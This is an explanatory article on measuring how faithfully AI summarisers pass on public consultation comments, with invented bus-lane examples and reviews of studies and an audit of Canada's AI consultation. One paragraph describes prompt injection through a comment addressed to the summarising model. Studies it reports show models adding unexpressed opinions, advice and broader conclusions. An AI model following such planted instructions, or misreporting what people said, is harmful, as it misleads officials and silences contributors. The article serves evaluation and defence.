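# Testing whether AI intermediaries faithfully pass on what people said

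## How an AI intermediary passes on what people said

An AI intermediary is a language-model system that condenses what people contribute to a public discussion, usually into a summary, for others to read afterwards. The contributions may be comments on a planned road, speeches in a debate or answers in an official interview. Much of the research concerns public consultations, in which a government publishes a plan and invites anyone to respond. US federal agencies must hold one for most new regulations. They publish the proposed rule, collect comments, and answer the significant ones before the rule becomes final. An official with ten thousand comments and a few weeks to read them will often read little beyond the summary.

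Officials relied on intermediaries long before language models. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalls in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them apart and sort the clippings into categories. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of giving such work to a language model. Polis is an online tool in which participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and software maps the groups who vote alike. In pilot experiments with Anthropic's model Claude, Small and colleagues saw great promise in automatic summaries of these conversations. They also found that the results suffered because the model could take in only a limited amount of text at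 once, and they warned that a model could misrepresent the participants.

The practice is well established in a few governments and experimental in many more. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), whose *DOCKET* dataset contains 42.3 million comments on US federal rules, count at least seven federal agencies that report using AI to help analyse comments. Their sources date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so seven is a minimum. By August 2026, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule (Lee, 2026, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*). In Britain, a government-built tool called Consult has supported 38 live consultations across 10 departments, and the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* promises all central departments access from 2027, subject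 to further testing. The Home Office has also tried language models on asylum interviews. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* draws on 50 uses of AI from 22 countries. Analysing large volumes of text is among the most common, but the 50 also include chatbots and translation tools, and the OECD's *Mapping the risks and challenges of using AI for citizen participation* classes 32 of them as pilots or ad hoc projects.

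### From contributor to reader

What a contributor says goes through up to four steps before it reaches the reader: transcription of anything spoken, extraction of the separate points, grouping of similar points, and drafting. A chatbot asked to summarize a folder of comments does the last three in one go, so nobody can inspect the results in between.

Some of what people said is lost before an AI intermediary processes it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accepts audio or video only with a written comment attached and treats the writing as the official comment, so anything conveyed only by voice is left out. When thousands of people send the same letter separately, the agency generally posts one sample and a count. While building a research dataset, Spangher and colleagues got usable text from only about 71% of the comments on the main federal website, because they could not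 access some records or read some PDF files.

The OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking* describes a Belgian citizens' panel in 2023 whose facilitators recorded the discussions and transcribed them with speech-to-text software, which saved time and made the record more accurate. Even small remaining errors can matter, since a missing "not" reverses a speaker's position and a wrong speaker label attributes a remark to the wrong person. Translation carries similar risks, and the OECD warns that uneven performance across languages can lose nuances in what linguistic minorities wrote.

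Extraction breaks each contribution into points. The EPA may use AI to pick out the "substantive" comments, separate the arguments inside them, sort those by theme and summarise single comments. The results depend on what the designers count as a point. Spangher and colleagues define a claim as a specific statement about an existing or hypothetical provision of a rule. That suits their purpose, but an angry comment that names no provision will yield little. Extraction can also separate a person's support from the condition they placed on it. Someone can also filter comments on purpose. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Government Executive that officials could simply have a system ignore any comment that mentions race or gender.

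Grouping similar points together saves a lot of time. France's national debate of 2019 drew 1.9 million online submissions, far more than a team could sort by hand, and the city of Cambridge estimated that an AI tool halved the time its staff needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 consultation, according to the OECD. But rare points end up inside the nearest large group or in a remainder that no one reads. Grouping also determines the counts that later shape emphasis, since a thousand copies of one letter can count as a thousand views or as one.

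When drafting, the model turns the groups into prose. If it was trained on a lot of writing about the subject, it can add a reason that people often give but that is absent from these comments. It can also slip into its own register. When Spangher and colleagues had models write comments on proposed rules, 60.3% of GPT-5-mini's claims were procedural, compared with 15.7% of the claims in human comments. Arguments from experience made up 0.8%, compared with 5.8% in human comments. Writing a comment is a different task from summarising other people's, so these figures show the model's habits but don't measure how much those habits affect its summaries.

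In the last step, someone reads the output, which is sometimes a page of prose and sometimes a dashboard of patterns and topics, as with *Consult*, from the British science and technology ministry (DSIT). Readers introduce a problem of their own when they assume the output is neutral and stop checking it, a habit known as automation bias. The EPA says its safeguard is that humans draft its responses and base them on the comments themselves. That works to the extent that those humans go back to the comments.

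### Ten comments on a bus lane

Suppose a city proposes a bus lane on a shopping street and receives ten comments, all invented here.

| | Contributor | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Commuter | Build it. My bus sits in traffic every single morning. |
| 2 | Nurse | I support the lane. Late buses make me late for hospital shifts. |
| 3 | Student | Yes please. My bus to college is never on time. |
| 4 | Retired resident | Good idea. Fewer cars would make the street quieter. |
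| 5 | Cyclist | I am for it, but only if bikes can use the lane. |
| 6 | Parent | In favour. My daughter misses her first lesson when the bus is late. |
| 7 | Baker | I am against it. My customers park where the lane would go. |
| 8 | Florist | Vans deliver to my shop at eight. Where will they stop? |
| 9 | Wheelchair user | The disabled bay by the pharmacy would go. I cannot collect my medicine without it. |
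| 10 | Taxi driver | Against. Spend the money on potholes first. |

A fair summary might read:

> Six of the ten commenters support the lane, mostly because buses run late, but one of the six supports it only if cyclists may use it. A baker opposes it because customers park there, and a taxi driver opposes it because he or she wants potholes fixed first. A florist asks where delivery vans would stop, and a wheelchair user needs a parking bay that the lane would remove.

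That summary uses 61 words for 111 words of comments, and it already omits the quieter street, the hospital shifts and the medicine. A longer version would lose less, but only the comments themselves would lose nothing, so fidelity cannot require completeness. Beth Simone Noveck writes in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what disappears. People Powered's *AI is changing citizen participation* reports that WeVis, a Thai group that gathers public input on constitutional reform, chose not to summarise discussions with AI at all, on the grounds that summaries favour the majority consensus.

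A tester has to decide which losses are acceptable, and that depends on what the summary is for. The EPA tells the public that commenting "is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment often informs the agency more than a thousand form letters. By that standard, the wheelchair user may be the most important person in the table, despite being only one of ten. A council that mainly wants to know how popular the lane is would look first at the six supporters.

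### The five faults

Added content is anything in the summary that no contribution backs up. If the fair summary also said "Supporters also expect cleaner air," that would be added content, because nobody mentioned air. A reader would have no reason to doubt it, though, since supporters of bus lanes often mention cleaner air and the claim is close to the retired resident's hope for fewer cars. The matching measure is support, the share of the summary's claims that the contributions back up. They back up all seven claims in the fair summary, so adding the sentence lowers support from 7/7 to 7/8.

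If the summary instead leaves out the clause about the wheelchair user, every remaining sentence is true and support stays at 100%, but the city no longer learns that someone would lose access to medicine. This omission lowers coverage, the extent to which the contributions appear in the summary, from ten commenters to nine. Coverage also depends on whether the tester counts people or reasons. The retired resident is one of the six supporters, but the summary doesn't mention the wish for a quieter street, so counting reasons gives a lower figure. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, a study of Canada's consultation on its AI strategy, Mahajan (2026) stresses that a summary with no fabricated claims can still systematically exclude minority views, and that tools for detecting fabrication will miss the exclusion.

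Wrong weight leaves everyone in and distorts the proportions:

> A baker opposes the bus lane because customers park where it would run. A florist asks where the vans that deliver at eight would stop. A wheelchair user cannot collect medicine without the bay by the pharmacy. A taxi driver opposes the lane and wants the money spent on potholes first. Others support it, mostly because buses run late, though one does so only if cyclists may use it.

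Again every sentence is true, but the summary leaves six of the ten contributors to the end, under the label "others", and gives them 17 of its 67 words. A hurried reader will conclude that the street is against the lane. Word counts are only a rough guide to weight, since one reason shared by four people takes fewer words than four separate reasons. The fair summary gives supporters only 23 of its 61 words, but it opens with the number of supporters.

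Framing is harder to pin down. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account in *Framing* (1993): to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient" so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Most of the bus-lane supporters define the problem as late buses, and the lane is their remedy. Compare:

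> The lane would take kerb space from a baker's customers, a florist's delivery vans and a wheelchair user. The baker opposes it, as does a taxi driver who wants potholes repaired first. Six of the ten commenters still support it, mostly because buses run late, though one of the six supports it only if cyclists may use the lane.

The facts and the count are still correct, but the summary now presents the loss of kerb space as the problem and the lane as its cause. The words "even so" also imply that the six supporters weighed this harm and accepted it, when none of them mentioned parking. Framing drift is this kind of difference between how the contributions frame an issue and how the summary frames it. Entman defines framing in terms of selection and salience, so framing drift overlaps with omission and wrong weight, and a measure of one of these faults will often pick up some of the others.

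Wrong attribution links a statement to someone who did not make it. If the fair summary swapped the florist and the taxi driver, it would say that the florist opposes the lane because of potholes and that the taxi driver asks about deliveries. Somebody did express each of these views, but the florist, who took no side, would be listed as an opponent, and an official who wanted to solve the delivery problem would call the wrong person.

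A fact-checker who had the ten comments would catch the false claims about cleaner air and the florist's potholes, but would pass the other three faulty summaries because they contain no false sentences.

### Basic measuring tools

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The nurse's and the student's comments, both about late buses, would have similar embeddings, and the embedding of the taxi driver's comment about potholes would differ more.

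Cosine similarity measures that closeness as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, $\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. In a made-up example with two numbers per embedding, the nurse's is (4, 1), the student's is (3, 1) and the taxi driver's is (1, 4). The nurse scores 0.997 with the student and 0.47 with the taxi driver. "Build the lane" and "do not build the lane" share a topic, so they can score high despite their opposite meanings.

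An entailment model classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The cyclist's comment implies "one supporter wants bikes in the lane". None of the ten comments implies or contradicts "supporters expect cleaner air", so the intermediary probably added that claim.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score another model's output, for instance by rating from 1 to 5 how well a summary represents the wheelchair user's comment. It handles paraphrase and context better than a fixed formula, but it also makes mistakes, so researchers compare its judgments with people's. Spangher and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare claims. They checked it against blind human labels on 52 pairs and found agreement of 0.87 and a kappa of 0.80.

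Kappa corrects agreement for chance: $\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two people label each of the ten bus-lane comments "supports" or "does not support", and disagree only about the cyclist, whose support is conditional. They agree on nine of the ten comments. One person labels six comments "supports" and the other labels five, so they would agree on half by chance, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

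Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. If residents rank the five faulty summaries from best to worst and an LLM judge gives the same order except that the top two are swapped, Spearman's rank correlation is 0.9. Because the measure uses only the order, a judge can reach 0.9 and still score all five summaries far too generously.

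## Claims and opinions that no contributor expressed

To find out whether an AI intermediary added anything, a tester checks each claim in the summary against the contributions. A model splits the summary into claims that can each be true or false on their own. A search then retrieves the passages most likely to back each claim, often the ones with the closest embeddings. An entailment model or an LLM judge decides whether those passages imply the claim. Finally, the tester divides the number of backed claims by the number of all claims:

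$$\text{support} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of claims, and $s_i$ is 1 if the contributions imply claim $i$ and 0 if they don't.

Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALOGEN*, ran a test of this kind on summaries of news articles. GPT-3.5 split the summaries into claims and checked each one against the article, and its verdicts matched hand labels on 91% of 100 sampled claims. *HALOGEN* reports the share of claims that are unsupported, which is 1 minus support. A claim counts as unsupported if the article does not imply it, even if the claim is true. That rule suits tests of an AI intermediary, because the reader wants to know what people said.

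Take a new summary of the ten bus-lane comments:

> Six of the ten commenters support the bus lane. Late buses make a nurse late for hospital shifts and make a parent's daughter miss her first lesson. Supporters also expect cleaner air. A baker opposes the lane because customers park there, and commenters want the city to fix potholes first.

| Claim | Closest comments | Backed? |
|---|---|---|
| Six of the ten commenters support the lane | All ten | Yes |
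| Late buses make a nurse late for hospital shifts | Nurse | Yes |
| A parent's daughter misses her first lesson when the bus is late | Parent | Yes |
| Supporters expect cleaner air | Retired resident | No |
| A baker opposes the lane because customers park there | Baker | Yes |
| Commenters want the city to fix potholes first | Taxi driver | Debatable |

Support is 5/6 (83%) if one taxi driver is enough to back a claim about "commenters", and 4/6 (67%) if not. The other steps can also cause errors. If the search returns only three comments per claim, the checker can find at most three supporters and may reject a correct count of six. If the splitter shortens the last claim to "potholes should come first", the plural "commenters" is lost and the claim passes easily.

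### How well automatic checkers agree with people

The oldest checkers, which also need the least compute, count how many of the summary's words appear in the source. They handle negation badly because a summary can reverse a speaker's position while keeping nearly all of the speaker's words. Embedding checkers compare meanings, but one invented detail barely changes the embedding of a long passage.

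*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) outlines the methods that came next. FactCC and SummaC check whether the source entails the summary. SummaC gives the model single sentences because entailment models are trained on short texts. QAGS and FEQA turn the summary into questions, such as "Who wants potholes fixed first?", and check whether the source gives the same answers. More recently, researchers have given an LLM judge the source and the summary and told it to mark anything in the summary that the source doesn't support.

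Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared several of these methods on 120 short hotel blurbs that a language model had written from longer descriptions. About 20 people judged each blurb, and the researchers correlated each checker's scores with the share of people who saw an error. The correlation was 0.67 for the best entailment model, 0.63 for plain word overlap, 0.57 and 0.12 for two embedding methods, and 0.08 for an older entailment model. Word overlap probably benefits from blurbs that reuse the hotel's wording, which a summary of a thousand differently worded comments cannot do. In a separate test of marking the exact errors, GPT-4o marked far too many and o3-mini far too few. The human benchmark was also questionable, because only 24% of the crowd workers who marked errors passed the attention checks.

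LLM judges have improved since. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on 2,044 labelled sentences from 412 summaries. It scored the checkers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful sentences a checker passes and the share of unfaithful ones it flags. Guessing scores 50%. GPT-5 scored 82.5%, or 83.6% with access to relevant web pages, while MiniCheck, a smaller model trained for this task, scored 60.8%. GPT-5 passed about 94% of the faithful sentences but flagged only 71% of the unfaithful ones. It had also helped find possible labelling errors for the annotators to review, which may have raised its score slightly. Models released since may do better.

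Atasoy and colleagues tested the cheaper GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which matched existing human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries. In the larger of their two datasets, though, a checker that approved everything would have scored 81.6%, because people had labelled only 18.4% of the summaries as faulty. But some of the labels were probably wrong. When both models disagreed with the label, two of the researchers looked again and sided with the models in 71% of cases in one dataset and 87% in the other, although they could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

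Agreement with people is also a lenient standard for a checker. Under the usual rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five open models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then compared the results with the single label people had given each summary. On two of four benchmarks, the human labels matched the average sentence score more closely than the worst one for all five models. On the other two, this held for three of the five. Zhang and colleagues then reviewed summaries that people had passed but in which all five models had flagged a sentence. Of 78 flagged sentences, 61 were real errors. A checker can therefore agree closely with people by passing the same flawed summaries, including the mostly accurate page with one invented sentence that a consultation team needs to catch.

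Teams can accept the sentences that an imperfect checker rates as faithful with high confidence, and check the rest themselves. Used this way, GPT-5 with web pages accepted over 60% of the sentences in Ding and colleagues' dataset, and fewer than 4% of those were unfaithful.

One shortcut is to generate the same text several times and distrust whatever varies. This misses mistakes that the model repeats. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, found that in 99% of the faulty cases in a set of financial summaries, all the repeated answers had the same meaning. The check would also miss a consistent political leaning.

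### Opinions are harder to check than facts

Suppose the summary says "Commenters raised legitimate concerns about parking." The baker's comment supports the claim that concerns were raised, but "legitimate" is the AI intermediary's own judgment, which no comment can imply or contradict. Researchers often leave such material out. Ravichander and colleagues excluded tasks that call for subjective opinions, and Schmidtová and colleagues did not count phrases like "a local gem" as errors because the blurbs were meant to flatter the hotels. Allowing such phrases is reasonable for advertising, but a council that reads "legitimate" may think this was the public's judgment.

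Recommendations cause a similar problem. "The city should move the disabled bay to the next street" is a sensible response to the wheelchair user's comment, but nobody proposed it. A "should" sentence is hard to call true or false, so it can be rewritten as a claim about people before it is checked. "A commenter asked the city to move the disabled bay" is plainly false. The same method works for adjectives. If a summary describes the concerns as "legitimate", the claim to check is "A commenter called the concerns legitimate", which is false because nobody did.

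This rewriting also keeps a belief from being presented as a fact. Ding and colleagues told their annotators to treat quotations with a clear source as reliable, so a summary could state their contents with confidence. Under that rule, "Fewer cars will make the street quieter" would be acceptable because the retired resident said it. A consultation summary should instead read "One resident expects a quieter street."

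Implied consensus is even harder to catch. "Residents want potholes fixed first" suggests a shared view, but the support test only checks whether some passage backs the claim, so one comment mentioning potholes out of a thousand can be enough to pass. An AI intermediary could pick the ten oddest comments out of a thousand, report each one accurately, and score 100%. A stricter tester would require a number with each use of "residents", "many" or "there is agreement" and check it against a count of all the contributions.

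Some additions are true. Ding and colleagues found that about 9% of summary sentences followed from the source only with outside knowledge. In one example, a summary said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had won the Masters, but the article said only that he had worn a green jacket. The checkers mostly marked such sentences as faithful. This is a serious gap in a consultation, because a model may add familiar reasons that no contributor gave, and those reasons are often true. Mahajan's audit of Canada's AI consultation, which the next section covers, found sentences in official summaries that could not be traced to any submission.

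### Lost qualifiers and broader conclusions

An AI intermediary can also change a claim by dropping a condition or overgeneralizing. If it omits "only if bikes can use the lane", the cyclist's support appears unconditional. If it changes "I cannot collect my medicine" to "Disabled residents cannot collect their medicine", it applies one person's situation to a whole group. A strict entailment check should reject both changes, but a lenient one may accept them because the key words all appear in the comments.

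Most of the measurements come from science. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

- A result about particular people becomes a general statement with no quantity attached. A trial had found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
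- The past tense becomes the present, so that a finding about one sample seems to hold everywhere.
- A description becomes advice. One study's authors wrote that their results supported the use of a Mediterranean diet after heart disease. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that doctors should consider it as a preferred diet.

For 100 medical abstracts, the share of texts with at least one broad conclusion was as follows:

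| Text | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Across all the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way, it raised the odds by a factor of 1.9. The Claude models' conclusions did not differ significantly in breadth from the originals. Summaries of medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion compared with summaries of the same articles that experts wrote for other doctors.

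These figures count changes of wording, some of which are harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified, and few readers would be misled by "is associated" in place of "was associated". The unrequested advice is more worrying for a consultation, because an official could mistake it for a public demand. One possible cause is that models read general statements more broadly than their writers intend, as *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests.

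*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a different measure. Models rewrote a scientific finding or a sentence from a radiology report, and GPT-5.4-mini judged whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. The distortion rate is the share of pairs in which the two texts differ in certainty. The judge's ratings correlated with the average human view at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical person. People agreed only weakly about which text sounded more certain, so the exact rates deserve some caution.

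When asked to rewrite a finding as a newspaper would report it, GPT-5.4 changed the certainty in 46% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 56% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70%. In news texts that people had written about such findings, the rate was 24%. The direction of the change depended on the model. Gemini made half of all the findings sound more certain, while GPT-5.4 made only 15% sound more certain and about 31% less certain. In a further experiment, closer to summarising consultations, smaller models summarised, paraphrased or simplified whole abstracts. They changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and increased it 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. Belem and colleagues had not yet checked their judge against human judgments on this longer task.

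The two studies had conflicting results on lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%, and they recommend doing so. In Belem and colleagues' tests, the same setting made distortion worse in every model. In the newer study, telling models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve certainty cut distortion in news rewriting from 64% to 42%, and the remaining errors went in both directions about equally. A team would have to test its own model and prompt.

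Summaries may be more likely to distort speech than academic prose, because people hedge in speech with phrases like "I guess" or "sort of" that look like filler. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese medical videos on YouTube, summaries removed conversational hedges and slightly increased the rate of formal ones. A resident who said "I suppose it might work, maybe" could therefore sound like a cautious expert or a firm supporter.

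### Where an added opinion comes from

An opinion that no contributor expressed can come from the model, from the operator who set up the tool, or from text inside a contribution.

A model's training can bias which reasons it gives and which words it treats as neutral. An operator's instructions can also slant a summary, even if no one intends it. The hotel blurbs sounded flattering because the company wanted them to. If a ministry asks for "constructive, actionable points", the model may turn comments that only complained into recommendations.

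A contributor can also write a sentence addressed to the model instead of the official. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stream of text, so they sometimes follow an instruction in a comment when they should have summarised it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The support test is a poor defence because the contributor can put the desired claim in the same comment, which gives the claim a source.

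A tester can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. If the opinion disappears when another model summarises the same comments under the same instructions, the first model's leaning is the likely cause. If it disappears with plainer instructions, the operator should rewrite the original ones. If it disappears when the tester removes a single comment that never expressed it, someone should read that comment closely.

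### Whose side models take

DOCKETBench measures the first of these sources, the model's own leanings. Spangher and colleagues built it from the DOCKET dataset, and it covers 558 US rulemakings, with 13,824 comments that contain 43,371 distinct claims. They gave five models a proposed rule, asked for feedback on it, and split the feedback into claims. An LLM judge then compared these claims with what people had said about the same rule.

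Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made. To see whose side the models took, Spangher and colleagues looked only at pairs of claims that made a point about the same thing, and computed

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{same}}{\text{same} + \text{opposing}}$$

for each group of commenters.

| Model | Claims that matched a human claim | Highest agreement | Lowest agreement |
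|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.5% | Government, 68% | Labour unions, 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.6% | Government, 65% | Labour unions, 48% |
| GPT-5 | 18.1% | Industry, 68% | Labour unions, 61% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.3% | Government, 47% | Labour unions, 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | Government, 68% | Expert organisations, 40% |

The study's headline figures, 68% for government (public bodies that filed comments) and 26% for labour unions, come from different models. The gap within any one model is smaller, and for GPT-5 it is only seven points. Other commenters also agreed with unions less than with any other group, so part of the gap reflects how unpopular the unions' positions were. But the models agreed with the unions even less than those commenters did. About three quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims.

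The models also opposed a proposal outright in only 5.1% of their claims, compared with 30.4% of human claims. If summaries showed the same pattern, they might describe the baker who is against the bus lane as suggesting changes to it. Asking the GPT models to write as a labour union changed their agreement with real unions by a few points at most.

The model wrote these answers when asked for its own comments, so they show a leaning that could affect summaries but don't establish that it does. A summariser is given the public's comments, but the models in the main test were not. Giving GPT-5 facts and citations from comments on other rules raised its match rate from 18.1% to 24.7%, and Spangher and colleagues conclude that the models lacked information more than instructions. Having the actual comments might therefore remove much of the skew. To find out, researchers would need to test summaries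 directly, for example by reversing every opinion in the input and seeing whether the summary reverses too.

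## Contributions that disappear from the summary

A support check can't reveal omissions, so a tester has to start from the comments and work out what happened to each one. Existing tools do this badly. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) removed one fact from each of 80 meeting summaries and ran eight checkers on both versions. They scored the checkers by AUROC, the probability that a checker rates an incomplete summary as more suspicious than a complete one. The best checker scored 0.64 and the worst 0.50, which is no better than chance.

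Those checkers had a known fact to look for. When thousands of people comment on a policy, nobody can list in advance everything the summary should keep. Mahajan's April 2026 audit of Canada's AI consultation works without such a list by measuring how close each person's response is to the nearest sentence of the official summary.

### The consultation and its summary

In October 2025, the federal department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about AI. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent in about 64,600 answers. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) describes how survey software and models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sorted the answers into themes, while staff reviewed the results at several stages. ISED required the system to sort at least 90% of answers correctly. The drafters then paraphrased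 some of the system's output and copied some directly into the report.

Mahajan studied two of the eight topics, each with a six-sentence summary. The education and skills summary recommends digital literacy for everyone, AI teaching in schools and a national literacy strategy, and ends with concerns about jobs, the environment and dependence on AI. The summary on safe AI and public trust recommends certification, independent audits and public education. Its last sentence reports that many respondents were strongly sceptical of generative AI and wanted strict regulation.

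Mahajan joined each person's answers to the three questions on a topic into one text. The audit leaves out texts of fewer than five words, near-duplicates, off-topic texts and anything in French. A model classified borderline off-topic cases, with instructions to keep any opposition to AI that engaged with the question. That left 2,496 responses on education and 2,757 on trust, with 2,392 people in both groups. The results therefore don't cover people who answered in French, which is a large gap in a bilingual country.

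### The coverage score

A participant's coverage score is the cosine similarity between their response and the closest summary sentence:

$$c(i) = \max_{j} \cos(e_i, s_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of participant $i$'s response and $s_j$ is the embedding of summary sentence $j$. Only the closest sentence counts, because one sentence about libraries is enough to represent a comment about libraries.

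Suppose three people comment on AI in education, and the summary has two sentences: "Schools should teach AI skills" and "Respondents worry about job losses." The comments and similarities are invented.

| Contributor | Comment | Similarity to "skills" sentence | Similarity to "jobs" sentence | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Teach AI basics in every high school. | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
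| Translator | My translation work has dried up since AI arrived. | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Grandparent | Children should learn to paint, plant and argue. | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.31 |

Mahajan counts a participant as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average:

$$c(i) < \bar{c} - \sigma_c$$

In the example, the average is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.16, so the cut-off is 0.34 and the grandparent falls below it. The translator scores only 0.48, even though the sentence about job losses conveys the complaint fairly well, if more generally than the comment does.

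The cut-off moves with the average, so if a better summary raised all three scores by 0.20, the cut-off would also rise by 0.20 and the grandparent would still count as excluded. Because the exclusion rate compares participants with one another, it can be the same for a good summary and a bad one.

Mahajan also calculates a Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |c_i - c_j|}{2n^2\bar{c}}$$

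The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same coverage and rises as coverage becomes more unequal. The three invented comments give 1.60/9, or 0.18. The audit reports 0.183 for education and 0.148 for trust, both significantly above zero, but any varied set of comments would pass that test. These figures also conflict with the audit's published averages and cut-offs. A Gini coefficient can't be higher than $\sigma_c/(\sqrt{3}\,\bar{c})$, which works out to about 0.14 for education and 0.12 for trust. Mahajan may have rescaled the scores before calculating the coefficients. Until someone explains the mismatch, the Gini figures are hard to use.

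### Six random participants

An average coverage of 0.51 means little without a comparison, so Mahajan computed a random-participant baseline. In each of 2,000 runs, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their responses as the summary, and recalculated everyone's coverage.

| Topic | Official summary | Random participants (standard deviation) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.514 | 0.565 (0.024) | −9.1% |
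| Trust | 0.533 | 0.579 (0.022) | −8.0% |

On average, random comments from six people were closer to what the public wrote than the official summary was. Mahajan argues that a good summary should at least do better than random comments, but doesn't suggest publishing them instead.

The audit gives the probability of such a low score by chance as less than 0.001. The gap is probably real, but the evidence appears weaker from the published figures. Both summaries are about 2.1 standard deviations below the random average, and on a normal curve about one random draw in 50 would score lower.

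It is less clear what causes the gap. Members of the public write more like each other than like departments, and embeddings pick up style as well as meaning. When Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, compared passages with the same content but different styles, their average similarity was only 0.79. That figure comes from a small embedding model, and the much larger one in the Canadian audit may be less sensitive to style. But the gap between the official summaries and the random participants is only about 0.05, so a modest style effect could explain much of it. A random response can also contain answers to all three questions, which gives it more chances to resemble someone else's three answers.

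Mahajan anticipated this problem and describes a further baseline that rewrites the official summary to remove differences of style and then measures it again. Unfortunately, the main results don't give a figure for this baseline, which would do much to settle the question. A tester could also rewrite the six random responses in official prose, and if they still beat the summary, style isn't the explanation.

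The audit's other overall measure is the Wasserstein distance. The coverage score lets every participant pick the closest sentence, even if they all pick the same one. The Wasserstein distance instead assigns an equal share of the participants to each sentence and looks for the assignment that needs the least movement:

$$W_2^2 = \min_{\gamma} \sum_{i,j} \gamma_{ij}\,\|x_i - y_j\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the positions of response $i$ and sentence $j$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the share of all responses that moves from $i$ to $j$. Suppose four comments lie on a line at 0, 0, 2 and 6, and two summary sentences lie at 0 and 2. Two comments are assigned to each sentence. Only the comment at 6 has to move, and it moves by 4, so the average squared movement is 16/4 = 4 and the distance is the square root of that, 2. Moving the second sentence to 4, midway between the comments at 2 and 6, reduces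 the distance to about 1.4.

For education, the distance was 0.706 for the official summary and averaged 0.671 for random participants, with a standard deviation of 0.022. For trust, it was 0.684 against 0.665, with a standard deviation of 0.024. The trust summary is less than one standard deviation from the random average, so this measure can't distinguish it from a random draw. An algorithm that picked real responses to minimize the distance reduced it to 0.594 for education and 0.580 for trust. Closer summaries were therefore possible, at least in the form of a list of quotations.

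### Who fell below the cut-off

On education, 421 participants (16.9%) fell below the exclusion cut-off, and on trust 422 did (15.3%). Mahajan describes them as effectively excluded. But about 15.9% of any normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation below its average, whatever the distribution measures. The rates at other cut-offs are also close to a normal curve, especially for education:

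| Cut-off | Education | Trust | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations below average | 31.8% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| 1 standard deviation below | 16.9% | 15.3% | 15.9% |
| 2 standard deviations below | 1.6% | 4.6% | 2.3% |

A headline saying that the summary left out one Canadian in six would therefore mostly reflect how "left out" was defined. The only unusual figure is the 4.6% for trust, which is twice what a normal curve gives and suggests that a small group gave responses far from every sentence in the summary.

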